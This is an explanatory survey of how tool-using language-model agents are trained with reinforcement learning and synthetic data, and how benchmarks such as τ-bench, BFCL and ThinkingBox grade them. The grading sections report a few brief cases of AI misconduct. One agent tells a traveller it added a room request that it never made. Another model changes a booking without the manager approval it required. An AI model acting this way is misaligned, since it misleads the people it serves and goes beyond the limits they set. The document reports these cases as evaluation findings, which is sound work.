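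Szot and colleagues generated 458,752 tasks in 64 apps with 10,472 functions. They then trained 849 models of four sizes on different selections to find out what kind of variety helps most. For the model with 9 billion parameters, 8 apps gave the best results with up to 512 tasks, but from 4,096 tasks onwards 64 apps were clearly better. Large training sets also benefited from repeating the same instruction with different databases and from more distractor data. The following formula summarizes the results:

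P = σ(c₀ + c₁ log₂(A × S × D)) × σ(b₀ + b₁ log₂ T)^ν

P is the score on unfamiliar tasks, scaled so that 0 is the untrained model's score and 1 is the best result observed. A is the number of apps, S the number of starting databases per instruction, D the amount of data in each database, and T the number of instructions per app. The function σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and the other letters are constants fitted to the results. The first factor sets a ceiling, and the second determines how close the model gets to it. Adding more tasks in the same apps therefore improves the score less and less, while adding new apps raises the ceiling.

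Szot and colleagues fitted the formula without the largest training runs and then used it to predict those runs' scores, with an average error of 0.03. A formula that used only the total number of tasks was off by 0.17. The researchers have tested the relationship only on data from their own pipeline, so the best mix may differ for other data.

### Reinforcement learning

A model trained only to imitate demonstrations gets no practice dealing with its own mistakes. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts, and a verifier gives each one a reward, often 1 for success and 0 for failure.

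A widely used algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which the model attempts the same task several times. Each attempt receives an advantage, a number that compares its reward with those of the rest of the group. Chen, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout-Time Intervention*, give it as

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / s

where rᵢ is the reward of attempt i, μ the mean reward of the group and s its standard deviation. (A tiny constant added to s prevents division by zero.)

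Suppose the model attempts the flight change four times and earns the rewards 1, 0, 0, 1. The mean is 0.5. Every reward lies 0.5 from the mean, so the standard deviation is also 0.5. The advantages are

(1 − 0.5) / 0.5 = +1 for attempts 1 and 4

(0 − 0.5) / 0.5 = −1 for attempts 2 and 3

Training then makes the model's outputs in attempts 1 and 4 more probable and those in attempts 2 and 3 less probable. To keep training stable, the algorithm limits how much one update can change a token's probability and penalizes the model for diverging from a reference copy.

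A rare success gets a larger advantage than a common one. If four attempts at a task earn rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, subtracting the mean (0.25) and dividing by the standard deviation (0.43) gives the success an advantage of +1.73 and each failure −0.58. If all four attempts fail or all four succeed, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them. The tasks therefore have to be neither too hard nor too easy for the model.

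Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on customer-service tasks and tested it on τ²-bench. The model's success rate rose from 31.0% to 46.5% on the airline tasks and from 45.6% to 67.5% on the shop tasks. On the telephone tasks, it stayed at 36.8%. The model often tried to call tools that only the customer could use, such as those for the phone's settings, and kept repeating the mistake.

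### One reward for twenty calls

GRPO gives every token of an attempt the same advantage. Suppose that in attempt 2 the model reads the right booking, searches the right date and then calls `change_flight` with BD420. Only the last call is wrong, but training makes all three calls less probable. Attempt 1 may include a needless search, which training makes more probable because the attempt succeeded.

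Over many attempts, the pushes for and against reading the booking partly cancel because it occurs in both successful and failed attempts, while choosing BD420 occurs only in failures. But a trajectory of twenty calls has many more actions that could explain a failure, and the model needs far more attempts to separate them. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. Several methods from 2026 address it by giving the model information about individual steps.

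### Learning to repair a step: ReGRPO

Zhang and Shou (2026) point out in *ReGRPO* that recorded trajectories rarely include recoveries, so a model that imitates them doesn't learn what to do after a mistake. To create examples of recovery, they took a correct step from a recording, changed its tool or an argument, and ran the altered call to get a real failure. GPT-4o then wrote a reflection giving the type of error, the evidence for it in the tool's result, and a plan to fix it. The original correct call completed the example.

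In the flight example, the altered call could search for 11 December instead of 12 December. The reflection would classify this as a wrong argument, cite the Friday departures in the results, and propose searching the next day. Fine-tuning teaches the model to write the reflection and the corrected call after the failure.

Reinforcement learning follows, but each attempt now covers just one step of the task, including the reflection and second call if the first call fails. The reward is 1 for success, minus a small penalty that grows with the length of the reflection. ReGRPO subtracts the group's mean from this reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Rewarding a single step gives the model much more specific feedback than one reward for the whole task.

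Zhang and Shou trained Qwen2-VL-7B, an older model that can read images, and tested it on two sets of tasks with images and documents. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for different forms of training.

| Training | GTA (229 tasks) | GAIA (446 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on successful trajectories | 53.9 | 17.0 |
| Fine-tuning on reflections and corrections | 58.6 | 19.0 |
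| Successful trajectories, then GRPO | 64.5 | 18.9 |
| Reflections, then GRPO with free-form reflections | 65.3 | 21.4 |
| Reflections, then ReGRPO | 67.7 | 23.4 |

Ordinary GRPO accounts for about 11 of the 14 points gained on GTA, but only 2 of the 6 gained on GAIA, where reflections contributed more. The three-part format scores about 2 points higher than free-form reflections on each test, a difference that could easily be chance given the number of tasks.

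In use, the model writes a reflection if a tool returns an error or an empty result, or if its token probabilities indicate that it was less confident in the call than in its earlier ones. The confidence check can catch failures that produce no error message. Asked about the calories in a smoothie, for instance, the model called an image tool that described the cutting board next to the glass. Low confidence prompted a reflection, and the model asked the tool about the smoothie instead.

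### Learning from critiques: CAST

A critic model can judge each tool call before it runs. In *CAST*, Saeidi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained critics with 4 and 8 billion parameters to do this. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, first attempted 500 τ-bench shop tasks five times each. Language-model agents then labelled every action as valid or invalid, checking for made-up information, broken company rules and wrong tools. These agents could consult the correct solution where one was available, but the critics had to learn to make the same judgments using only the information available at that point in the conversation.

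Qwen3-32B then attempted the tasks again while the critic checked each action and sent doubtful ones back for revision. Saeidi and colleagues kept the successful trajectories, including the critiques, and fine-tuned small Qwen3 models on them. They also trained comparison models on successful trajectories without critiques. The table shows the percentage of τ-bench tasks that the models solved without a critic, per attempt and in all four attempts.

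| Model and training | Shop: per attempt | Shop: all four | Airline: per attempt | Airline: all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, no extra training | 7.2 | 6.1 | 32.5 | 24.0 |
| 4B, successful trajectories | 27.6 | 12.2 | 13.5 | 8.0 |
| 4B, CAST | 26.1 | 16.5 | 19.0 | 12.0 |
| 8B, no extra training | 14.1 | 5.2 | 13.5 | 8.0 |
| 8B, successful trajectories | 27.6 | 12.2 | 14.0 | 6.0 |
| 8B, CAST | 30.0 | 14.8 | 9.5 | 6.0 |

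On the shop tasks, most of the improvement in the success rate per attempt came from training on successful trajectories. For the 4B model, the critiques did not raise this rate further, but they made success more consistent. The model solved 16.5% of tasks in all four attempts instead of 12.2%, a difference of only about five tasks. The airline results are worse, and they matter for the question of transfer below.

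The critic was also useful during a task. When the 8B critic checked Qwen3-32B's calls, the share of tasks solved in all four attempts rose from 11.5% to 19.5%, averaged over the shop, the airline, a telephone company and a health service. The average success rate per attempt hardly changed. GPT-4.1, prompted to act as a critic without special training, lowered the share solved in all four attempts to 6.0%. In almost half of its judgments, GPT-4.1 flagged a correct action as wrong, compared with 11.4% for the trained critic, which led Qwen3-32B to make needless revisions.

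### Correcting attempts that all fail: rollout-time intervention

Chen and colleagues, who work mainly at the Chinese technology company Alibaba, address the groups from which GRPO learns nothing because every attempt failed. Their method, rollout-time intervention, repairs one of the attempts while it is running. By default, the model in training also plays the three roles that this requires:

1. A validator, which can see the criteria for the reward, looks for a step that would make the task fail. It ignores detours from which the model could still recover.
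2. A corrector rewrites that step, changing as little as possible.
3. A verifier rejects the new step if it relies on information that the model could not have had at that point.

Suppose all four attempts at the flight change end with the customer on BD420. The corrector may change the flight number in the last call to BD412 and justify this with the departure times and fares in the search results. It must not make this correction before the model has run the search, because that would teach the model to guess flight numbers.

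The repaired attempt must also resemble what the model would have written on its own. The software computes the attempt's perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is under the model without the validator's hints, and discards the attempt if the value exceeds 5. A value of 5 means the model gave each token a probability of about one in five on average. Training then puts extra weight on the tokens that the hints made much more probable, since these probably contain the decisive change.

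If the repaired attempt succeeds and the other three still fail, the group's rewards become 1, 0, 0, 0, which gives the model something to learn from. The table shows Qwen3-8B's success rate per attempt, in percent. The navigation tasks use a real map service, and the hard tasks come from the Claw-Eval benchmark.

| Tasks | No extra training | GRPO | Rollout-time intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench, telephone | 36.8 | 36.8 | 61.4 |
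| τ²-bench, shop | 45.6 | 67.5 | 73.7 |
| τ²-bench, airline | 31.0 | 46.5 | 56.0 |
| Navigation | 22.7 | 35.3 | 57.3 |
| 20 hard tasks | 18.8 | 22.5 | 50.0 |

The gains over GRPO were largest on the tasks where ordinary training had helped least or left the most room for improvement. Without the verifier, the telephone score fell to 38.6%, barely above GRPO, and the navigation score fell to 26.0%, well below it. Corrections that leak the answer can therefore be worse than giving no corrections. Removing the perplexity limit lowered the telephone score to 54.4%, while removing the extra weighting lowered it by less than a point.

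On the 20 hard tasks, the newer Qwen3.5-9B learned more from its own corrections than from those of a stronger model with 397 billion parameters. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the larger model's steps being less like what the smaller one would write. Training on its own corrections brought Qwen3.5-9B to 85.0%, compared with 52.5% for GRPO, but Chen and colleagues had generated training data specifically for these tasks.

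ReGRPO, CAST and rollout-time intervention all use information about the correct solution during training, so they are easiest to apply to tasks that somebody has already solved or that a program can check.

### Data that matches a benchmark: Auto-BenchMax

Developers can also build training data for a particular benchmark. A write-up on the Korean forum PyTorchKR describes *Auto-BenchMax* (2026), an open project that generates tasks in a benchmark's own environment, records successful trajectories and fine-tunes a model on them. After one round, Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, an open-weight model with 30 billion parameters, rose from 19.1 to 40.4 on the public part of MCP-Atlas and from 36.0 to 85.1 on the telephone tasks of τ²-bench. The data from that round contains only 1,312 training examples.

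Auto-BenchMax builds tasks differently depending on how the benchmark scores them. If a program checks the result, Auto-BenchMax first constructs a correct solution and confirms that the program accepts it and rejects a wrong one. It then writes the request and records trajectories. If a language model judges the answer, as in MCP-Atlas, a strong model first attempts the task with the real tools. Auto-BenchMax then extracts facts from the model's answer as the criteria for success, and discards the task if there are fewer than three.

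In an early attempt, the developer generated 1,000 tasks for a shop benchmark, but training on them lowered the model's score because their structure differed from that of the official tasks. Of the official tasks, 39% required at least two changes to the database and 33% required the model to report information to the customer. None of the generated tasks required either, so the model learned to find the customer, read one order, take one action and stop. The project now compares such statistics before and after generating data and treats any difference as a bug.

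*BehaviorPilot* (2026) divides tool use into types of behaviour, generates training data for each, and in later rounds concentrates on the types the model does badly. With this training, Qwen3-8B had better overall performance on three benchmarks than Qwen3-32B, which is four times larger.

Auto-BenchMax's gains show that a small amount of well-matched data can teach a model a particular kind of task, but they are weak evidence of skill with unfamiliar tools. The telephone tasks combine a limited set of small faults, so training on similar combinations probably covers most of the individual repairs in the test. Scale AI's *Open sourcing MCP Atlas* explains that the company keeps 500 MCP-Atlas tasks private to prevent overfitting, which is when a model learns the particulars of a test instead of the general skill. Auto-BenchMax reports its score on the public tasks. Even a good score on the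 private ones would not establish skill with unfamiliar tools, because the model would already be familiar with the benchmark's 36 servers. Auto-BenchMax's developer warns that public benchmarks are no longer a reliable measure and recommends internal tests. The unreliability of public benchmarks also affects how to read leaderboards.

### Do the gains carry over to unfamiliar tools?

The strongest evidence of transfer comes from Szot and colleagues, who trained models only on invented apps and tested them on other benchmarks. The table shows the success rates of Qwen3.5-9B in percent. The AppWorld results are for the harder part of that benchmark, which simulates everyday phone apps. ASTRA-Bench simulates an assistant with access to a user's personal data.

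| Training data | AppWorld | ASTRA-Bench | BFCL multi-turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.4 | 71.8 | 39.3 |
| Nemotron-Agentic | 20.8 | 67.7 | 39.7 |
| SynthAPI, 32,768 tasks from 32 apps | 53.0 | 74.2 | 47.5 |
| SynthAPI, 32,768 tasks from 64 apps, more varied databases | 56.2 | 75.5 | 49.9 |
| SynthAPI, full dataset, four passes | 77.0 | 76.8 | 53.6 |

Each training task involved a single app, yet the model improved greatly on AppWorld, where tasks can combine several. Part of this gain may come from the model learning to look up the available tools, read their documentation and write its calls as Python code. The gains on the other two benchmarks were smaller. SynthAPI has no simulated customer, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether a model learns to ask questions or get confirmation.

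Nemotron-Agentic lowered two of the three scores. Szot and colleagues attribute its poor results to its short and relatively simple tasks. The simulated tools are not necessarily the cause, because SimSAT, which also uses a language model to make up the tools' replies, raised the same model's AppWorld score to 65.4%.

CAST shows that training on one service can harm performance on another. After training on the shop, the 4B model's success rate on airline tasks fell from 32.5% to 19.0%. Training on successful shop trajectories without critiques lowered it more, to 13.5%, so the critiques did not cause the loss. The CAST model improved from 22.5% to 33.8% on health service tasks and hardly changed on telephone company tasks. These tests have only 50, 20 and 18 tasks, but the drop on the airline is large. The models may have learned the shop's rules and habits along with more general skills.

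*Unlocking Implicit Experience* (2026) found better transfer from training on tool-use trajectories generated from ordinary text, including how-to articles. Although none of this data came from the τ²-bench domains, the resulting models matched or beat models trained on data made for the benchmark's airline and shop domains when tested on tasks from those two domains. The small tool selector by Zhou and colleagues likewise kept an advantage on most of the new catalogues they tried.

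The variety of the training data could explain much of this pattern. CAST used one shop with 14 tools, while SynthAPI used 64 apps with thousands of functions, and its results improved with more apps once there were enough tasks. The studies also differ in their models, teachers and tests, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of variety. For an airline that always uses the same three tools, training on closely matched tasks may still be better, as long as the airline tests the model on requests outside the training data.

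## Testing and scoring tool use

An airline testing its assistant has to decide what counts as a success, and a poor rule gives a wrong score however well the model works. For *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026) asked three experts to review 496 test runs from four widely used benchmarks. The experts disagreed with the official verdict on 92 (18.5%). The paper also presents a rival benchmark, so its authors had a reason to look for faults, but independent audits have found similar ones.

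### Five ways to grade a run

In the flight example, the model should move booking K7Q2MX to BD412 with the customer's agreement. A tester can check this in five ways.

| Method | What it checks | What it can miss | Good work it may reject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match the call | The model wrote `change_flight` with K7Q2MX and BD412 | A call that fails when it runs, or a false reply to the customer | A different call that does the same job |
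| Execute the call | The call runs and returns a valid result | A valid call to the wrong flight, if the check only looks for errors | A correct call during an outage |
| Check the final state | The booking is on BD412 and nothing else has changed | A change made without consent, or a false reply | A harmless difference in the database |
| Check claims in the answer | The reply gives BD412, 09:35 and $54 | A change that the model reported but never made | A correct reply that differs from a faulty reference |
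| LLM judge | A second model considers the conversation successful | Anything the judge overlooks | Anything the judge misreads |

The first four methods all need a correct reference. *Switchcraft* (2026) reports wrong function calls and parameter values in the reference answers of ConFETTI, a 506-entry test that compares a model's calls with reference calls. A model that wrote the right call for one of these entries lost a point. To fix the errors, GPT-5 flagged suspicious entries and a person decided on each correction.

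Checking only the agent's answer can miss actions it claimed but never took. Microsoft describes an agent that told a traveller it had added a request for a quiet room, but the booking's special requests field was still empty. Checking the final state catches this error, but when the expected state is no change, it can pass a run in which the model failed to do the task. In one run reviewed by Vaghasiya and colleagues, a customer wanted to return two orders, and the model transferred the customer to a human without making the return. The run counted as a success because the database matched the reference.

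An LLM judge can assess qualities that are hard to check with code, such as whether an explanation was clear, but someone has to check its judgments. In *Counsel*, Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues (2026) had three data scientists review the errors that judges flagged in customer-service and programming tasks. When the best judge flagged an error, the error was real about 88% of the time, but the judge explained it correctly only about 65% of the time. More capable judges and more reasoning both improved the results. The reviewers looked only at steps a judge had flagged, so the study doesn't measure how many errors the judges missed.

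The rate of wrong verdicts in the audit by Vaghasiya and colleagues differed between benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Main grading method | Runs reviewed | Verdicts the experts rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench, shop | Final state and checks of the messages | 112 | 9.8% |
| MCP-Atlas | Claims in the answer, scored by a model | 89 | 13.5% |
| BFCL | Syntax tree and state | 200 | 20.0% |
| LiveMCPBench | LLM judge | 95 | 30.5% |

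These figures suggest that a lead of a few points can come from the grading. We can't use them to rank the methods, because the tasks differ and each benchmark was run with only one model.

Program checks and judges work better together. In Tool-Veritas, the benchmark that Vaghasiya and colleagues propose, programs first check the state of the environment. A judge then assesses only what the programs can't, and it can't overrule a failed check. Experts agreed with 401 of 420 verdicts, and in the other 19 the benchmark was too strict. The result is promising, but the researchers tested their own design on their own tasks.

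### The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard

BFCL has moved from the first of these methods to the third. Patil, Mao and colleagues explain in *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* that the first version can cover thousands of functions because it compares calls with a reference without running them. A program parses each call into a syntax tree that holds the function's name, its parameters and their values. Calls match even if their arguments are in a different order, but BD420 does not match BD412.

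BFCL also has tasks in which the program executes the call. According to EvalScope, a toolkit for testing models, this checks whether the call works, for example whether a file operation succeeds. BFCL's third version added conversations with several turns and a check of the resulting state.

Kovalenko and Redchych read the code of this check. It uses 200 conversations with simulated services. After each turn, the program does the following:

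1. It decodes the model's calls and silently drops any output that it can't decode.
2. It executes the model's calls on one copy of the services and the reference calls on another.
3. It compares the public data in the two copies. It ignores private data, such as which folder the file system is currently in.
4. It checks that every result of the reference calls also appears among the results the model has obtained so far, in any order.

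The turn passes if both comparisons succeed. Extra calls don't lower the score as long as the state matches at the end. If the flight change were a BFCL task, a model could run the same search five times before booking BD412 and still get full marks. In practice, though, such calls cost money. Across 11 open-weight models, unnecessary steps used between 2% and 28% of all input tokens.

A model that asks a question instead of making a call usually fails the turn, because the scripted user never answers. In 203 turns, however, the test withholds a function or a parameter and gives the model credit for asking for it.

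A state comparison can also be too strict. In a sample of 50 conversations, Vaghasiya and colleagues found that BFCL marked 25 as failures, and 20 of those had a state mismatch. In some of the 20, the model had left out a necessary action, but in others the states differed only in punctuation or in a field unrelated to the request.

BFCL is still fairly current. Version 4 added tests of web search, memory and sensitivity to formats. The latest software release listed on its package page is from 23 March 2026, and Kovalenko and Redchych still used that release in November.

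Scores from the software may not be comparable with the public leaderboard if the tester runs only part of the test. An option for partial runs skips missing answers without a warning and computes the score from the rest, while the summary scores count every category that the tester didn't run as zero.

### pass@k and pass^k

The same model can solve a task in one trial and fail it in the next, so a tester should run each task several times. Suppose a model succeeds in c of n trials. Two formulas estimate how it would do in k trials:

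pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and it is zero if b is larger than a. If k of the n trials are drawn at random, the first formula gives the chance that at least one of them is a success, and the second gives the chance that all of them are. The tester calculates the value for each task, then averages the values over all tasks.

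A model that succeeds in 6 of 8 trials has a plain success rate of 75%. With k = 4, there are C(8, 4) = 70 ways to draw four of those trials. Only two trials failed, so every draw contains a success, and pass@4 is 100%. C(6, 4) = 15 draws contain only successes, so pass^4 is 15/70, or 21%. A developer could advertise the same eight trials as 100% or 21%, depending on the metric.

*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) describes pass@k as an upper bound on success with repeated attempts and pass^k as a lower bound on consistent performance. Which one matters depends on the use. If a programmer can run tests on four versions of a program and keep the one that works, pass@4 is informative. An airline can't change a customer's flight four times and keep the best result, so it needs pass@1, the plain success rate, and pass^k, which estimates how often it can repeat the same service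 without a failure.

Some testers estimate pass^k by raising the observed success rate to the power k, which gives too high a value on average. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of succeeding at a task, so the true chance of two successes in two trials is 25%. A tester who runs two trials sees zero, one or two successes with probabilities of 25%, 50% and 25%. Squaring the observed success rate gives 0, 0.25 or 1 in these cases, which averages 37.5%. The formula above gives 0, 0 or 1, which averages the correct 25%.

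### Twenty trials per task: ThinkingBox

In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) ran each of the 507 tasks in their benchmark, ThinkingBox, twenty times. The tasks come from a shop, a travel company, a car insurer and the internal support desks of a bank and a consulting firm. The model must follow a written policy and talk to a simulated user, who reveals some facts only when asked. Every trial starts from a fresh copy of the databases, so one trial can't affect another.

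Afterwards, programs check the final records for wrong, missing and extra changes. In 30 tasks, further checks cover the final reply, for example whether it contains a required disclosure. The trial succeeds only if every check passes. Different sequences of calls can pass because the checks cover only the outcome.

Claude Opus 5 had the highest average success rate of the untrained models, 66.5%, and a pass^20 of 47.5%. If it had the same chance of success on every task, its pass^20 would be 0.03%, so it must solve about half of the tasks almost every time. Kimi-K3, an open-weight model, averaged 57.4%, within 10 points of Claude Opus 5, but its pass^20 was 17.6%. The much smaller Qwen3.8-27B averaged 51.7% and solved 89.4% of the tasks at least once, but its pass^20 was 10.9%.

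The last figure seems too high. With twenty trials, pass^20 should equal the share of tasks that the model solved every time. According to *ThinkingBox* (2026), a follow-up post from Microsoft, Qwen3.8-27B did so on 38 tasks (7.5%). Li and colleagues may have raised each task's success rate to the twentieth power, which gives a task with 19 successes a score of 0.36 instead of 0. Comparing pass^k between papers therefore requires checking the formula each one uses.

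An average over all tasks can also hide large differences between kinds of work. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 68.6% of trials in the shop but in only 8.3% at the car insurer. A company should look at the results for tasks like its own, or run its own test.

Running each task twenty times makes the average only slightly more precise. The standard error for Claude Opus 5 was 1.9 points, and with a single trial per task it would have been about 2.1. Most of the uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks, and repeating the same tasks doesn't reduce it. Repetition reduced the standard error more for Kimi-K3, from about 2.2 points to 1.6, because its results varied more from trial to trial. Repeated trials are mainly useful for showing which tasks a model can do reliably.

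Even a perfect record leaves room for failures. If a model succeeds in all n trials of a task, the highest failure rate that is still plausible at the 95% level is 1 − 0.05^(1/n):

| Trials, all successful | Highest plausible failure rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 8 | 31% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

An airline needs about 300 trials without a failure to be confident that a particular kind of flight change fails less than 1% of the time.

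### Reliability beyond repeated success

A model can also be unreliable in ways that pass^k does not measure. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, borrow from fields such as aviation and nuclear power and define twelve measures in four groups:

| Group | What the measures cover |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether the result, the sequence of actions and the cost stay the same between runs |
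| Robustness | How much of its accuracy the model keeps when tools fail, formats change or someone rewords the request |
| Predictability | Whether the model's stated confidence matches its success |
| Safety | How often the model breaks a rule, and how serious the consequences are |

One measure of consistency is the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the share of successful runs. A task scores 1 if the model always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. With four successes in five runs, the score is (1.6 − 1)² = 0.36. A model that fails every run also gets a perfect score, so this measure is only useful alongside the success rate.

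Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They ran each task five times under normal conditions. They also reworded the instructions, changed the format of the tools and made tools fail with a probability of 20%. The tasks came from τ-bench's airline domain and from GAIA, a test that requires web research and work with files.

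Overall reliability improved only a little in these two years, although accuracy rose considerably. Reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and very small on GAIA. Most models handled tool failures and changed formats well but did worse when instructions were reworded. Newer models estimated their overall chance of success more accurately, but on GAIA they were no better at identifying which of their answers were wrong. This means a harness can't safely use such a model's confidence to decide when to call a human.

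Rule violations became less frequent, and wrong charges or refunds were the most common kind. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately from the overall score because an average could hide a rare but very serious failure. An LLM judge identified the violations, so the exact rates are uncertain. The study also used only one harness per benchmark, and another harness could give different results.

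Faulty tasks can distort measures of reliability as well as accuracy. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of the original 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. The models appeared more overconfident when the faulty tasks were included, because an incorrect answer key can mark a correct solution as a failure and make the model's confidence in it look misplaced.

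### Invalid tasks and missing failures: the J-tau audit

The developers of τ-bench have since revised it, but errors remain. Yano, Hirako and colleagues (2026) checked its tasks while translating it into Japanese for *J-tau*. They ran every airline and shop task three times with GLM-5.2, a strong open-weight model, and examined those it failed at least twice. They found that 6 of the 50 airline tasks and 12 of the 114 shop tasks were invalid, about 11% overall. Because they used only one model to pick which tasks to examine, they may have missed some invalid ones.

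In some tasks, the customer's instructions don't say which payment card to use, so the model passes only if it picks the card in the reference solution. One airline task asks for a flight of at most three hours including layovers, but the flight in the reference solution takes seven and a half hours. In another, a customer cancels two reservations and asks for the total cost of the remaining flights. The right answer is $708, but the test requires $1,628, which includes flights the customer no longer has. Vaghasiya and colleagues found the same error independently.

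Strong models solved nearly all the valid airline tasks but failed most of the faulty ones. In English, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 95.1% of trials on the 41 tasks that needed no changes and in 27.8% on the six faulty ones. After the repairs, it succeeded in 77.8% on those six in the Japanese version. The faulty tasks thus limited the score, and a better model could exceed that limit only by luck.

Yano and colleagues also found an error in how τ-bench calculates its average. If a model returns an empty message or a tool call with malformed JSON, the software treats this as a technical fault, retries up to three times and then leaves the trial out of the average. These are usually failures of the model, so leaving them out raises the scores of the models that fail this way most often. The table shows the airline scores as originally calculated and with these trials counted as failures.

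| Model | Original calculation | Failures included |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 93.3 | 28.7 |
| GLM-5.2 | 89.3 | 87.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 85.3 | 87.3 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 77.3 | 74.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 68.0 | 62.7 |

The original calculation ranked Qwen3.5-4B, which has only 4 billion parameters, first among the 11 models in this comparison. But half of its 150 airline trials ended in an empty message, so it can't have succeeded in more than half. The fair calculation ranked it last. Most strong models scored about the same under both calculations. GPT-5.6 Sol scored two points higher under the fair one. Counting more failures can't raise a score, so its two scores must come from different runs, and differences of this size may be due to chance.

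Some trials fail for technical reasons, and a tester should not count these against the model. ThinkingBox reports infrastructure failures separately and never counts them as failed tasks, according to the documentation of OpenEnv, a framework for running such environments. J-tau also removes trials in which the simulated user makes an error, but it counts an empty or malformed output from the model as a failure.

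### Unfaithful simulated users

A simulated user who forgets an instruction or invents a fact can make a task impossible. Human reviewers found such errors in many τ²-bench conversations. In J-tau's shop tasks, GLM-5.2 failed 63 of 342 trials. GPT-5.6 Sol, acting as a judge, attributed 36 of these failures to the simulated customer, 23 to GLM-5.2 and 4 to the evaluation. Excluding those 36 trials would raise the success rate from 81.6% to 91.2%. Yano and colleagues suspect that the simulated customer follows its instructions less closely in Japanese than in English, so it may account for a smaller share of failures in the English original.

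An LLM judge can also wrongly mark a simulated user's message as unfaithful to the user's instructions. For ThinkingBox, two LLM judges assessed 19,390 messages from simulated users, and two people reviewed 120 of them. The people mostly agreed when the judges marked a message faithful, but much less often when the judges marked it unfaithful. Testers should therefore have people read a sample of the messages marked unfaithful before removing any trials.

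A faithful simulated user can still be unrealistic. ThinkingBox's users cooperate and never change their goal, so the benchmark can't measure how a model handles a customer who accepts BD420 and then remembers a conflicting appointment.

### Harnesses, prompts and parsers

The software around the model affects the score too. τ-bench's prompt tells models to produce output in JSON. In the Japanese version, Kimi-K3 often followed this instruction when replying to the customer, instead of writing ordinary sentences, which counted as a failure. On the 80 shop tasks that needed no changes, it scored 84.2% in English and 47.5% in Japanese. Part of this gap probably comes from the instruction rather than from the model's Japanese. Yano and colleagues plan to remove the instruction.

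Rules about retries and limits also affect scores. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, gained 7.5 points on MCP-Atlas when Scale AI changed its judge and its rules. BFCL drops output its parser can't decode, so a call in a format the parser doesn't expect can look like a missing call. Two scores are therefore comparable only if they come from the same version of the benchmark and the same harness settings.

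### Differences between runs

Vaghasiya and colleagues ran LiveMCPBench's 95 tasks 23 times with the same model and settings. The scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%, with a mean of 69.4% and a standard deviation of 5.4 points. A developer who published only the best run could claim a lead of almost 19 points over one who published the worst.

Part of this variation comes from the grading. In each run, a language model writes new criteria for every task in one request and applies them in another, so the same work can pass in one run and fail in the next. But scores on a test of this size would vary even with a perfect judge. If the model had a 69.4% chance of passing each task, the standard deviation would be 4.7 points. The experiment repeated the whole test each time, so it can't separate the two causes. To measure how much of the variation comes from the judge, a tester would have to grade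 the same recorded trajectories several times.

### Training on similar tasks

A high score may also reflect training on tasks like those in the test. Auto-BenchMax more than doubled one model's score on τ²-bench's telephone tasks with data built for that benchmark. In a less extreme case, Microsoft's researchers trained Qwen3.8-27B with GRPO for 50 steps on tasks that were not in the ThinkingBox benchmark, but used the benchmark's final-state checks as the reward. The number of tasks the model solved in all twenty trials rose from 38 to 107, and its average success rate rose from 51.7% to 60.8%.

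In one task, a traveller asks to move a $1,450 hotel booking to another type of room, a change that requires a manager's approval. Before the training, the model made the change without approval in 15 of 20 trials. Afterwards, it left the booking unchanged in all 20. The training apparently made the model more reliable on tasks it could already sometimes solve. The number of tasks it solved at least once fell slightly, from 453 to 446, as PyTorchKR reports in *ThinkingBox-Training 공개* (2026).

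It is unclear how far this improvement would carry over to other companies. According to the same write-up, Microsoft's announcement described the benchmark and the training tasks as coming from different domains, while the project's documentation described them as coming from the same domains. Microsoft has not published the 187 training tasks, so outsiders can't measure how similar they are to the benchmark. The result is good evidence that a company can make a model more reliable at its own kind of work, but weaker evidence of how the model would do elsewhere.

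### Scores near the ceiling

A test can no longer rank models once several of them solve almost every task. On J-tau's 114 telephone tasks, Claude Fable 5 scored 99.4% and GLM-5.2 scored 98.2%, a gap of about one task. In the English version, four of the 11 models scored above 92%, even with failures counted fairly. Such a test can still show that a new version of a model is worse, but comparing strong models requires harder tasks or more demanding measures, such as pass^k.

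### A procedure for testing

The following procedure suits a company that wants to choose a model or find out whether its assistant is ready for customers. Someone who only needs to judge a published score can use it as a checklist.

1. Collect tasks from real requests, after removing personal data. Include vague requests, changes of mind, tool failures and requests that the model should refuse. About 100 tasks keep the standard error of the success rate below 5 points, and 400 keep it below 2.5. Keep some tasks private and out of any training data.

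2. Write checks for each task. Start with the final state, including everything that must not change. Check the trajectory for required steps, such as the customer's consent before `change_flight`, and check the reply for required facts. Use an LLM judge only for what a program can't decide.

3. Test the checks before testing any model. A correct solution must pass, and so must a second correct solution that takes a different route. A wrong flight must fail, as must doing nothing when the task requires a change.

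4. Fix the conditions. Record the versions of the model, benchmark, harness, simulated user and judge, along with the prompts, reasoning settings and limits on calls. Reset the environment before every trial.

5. Run a small pilot and have people read successful and failed trajectories. Look closely at tasks that a strong model always fails, since the task itself may be wrong. Compare the judge's verdicts with those of people, including on runs where it found no error. Correct any faults and run every model again.

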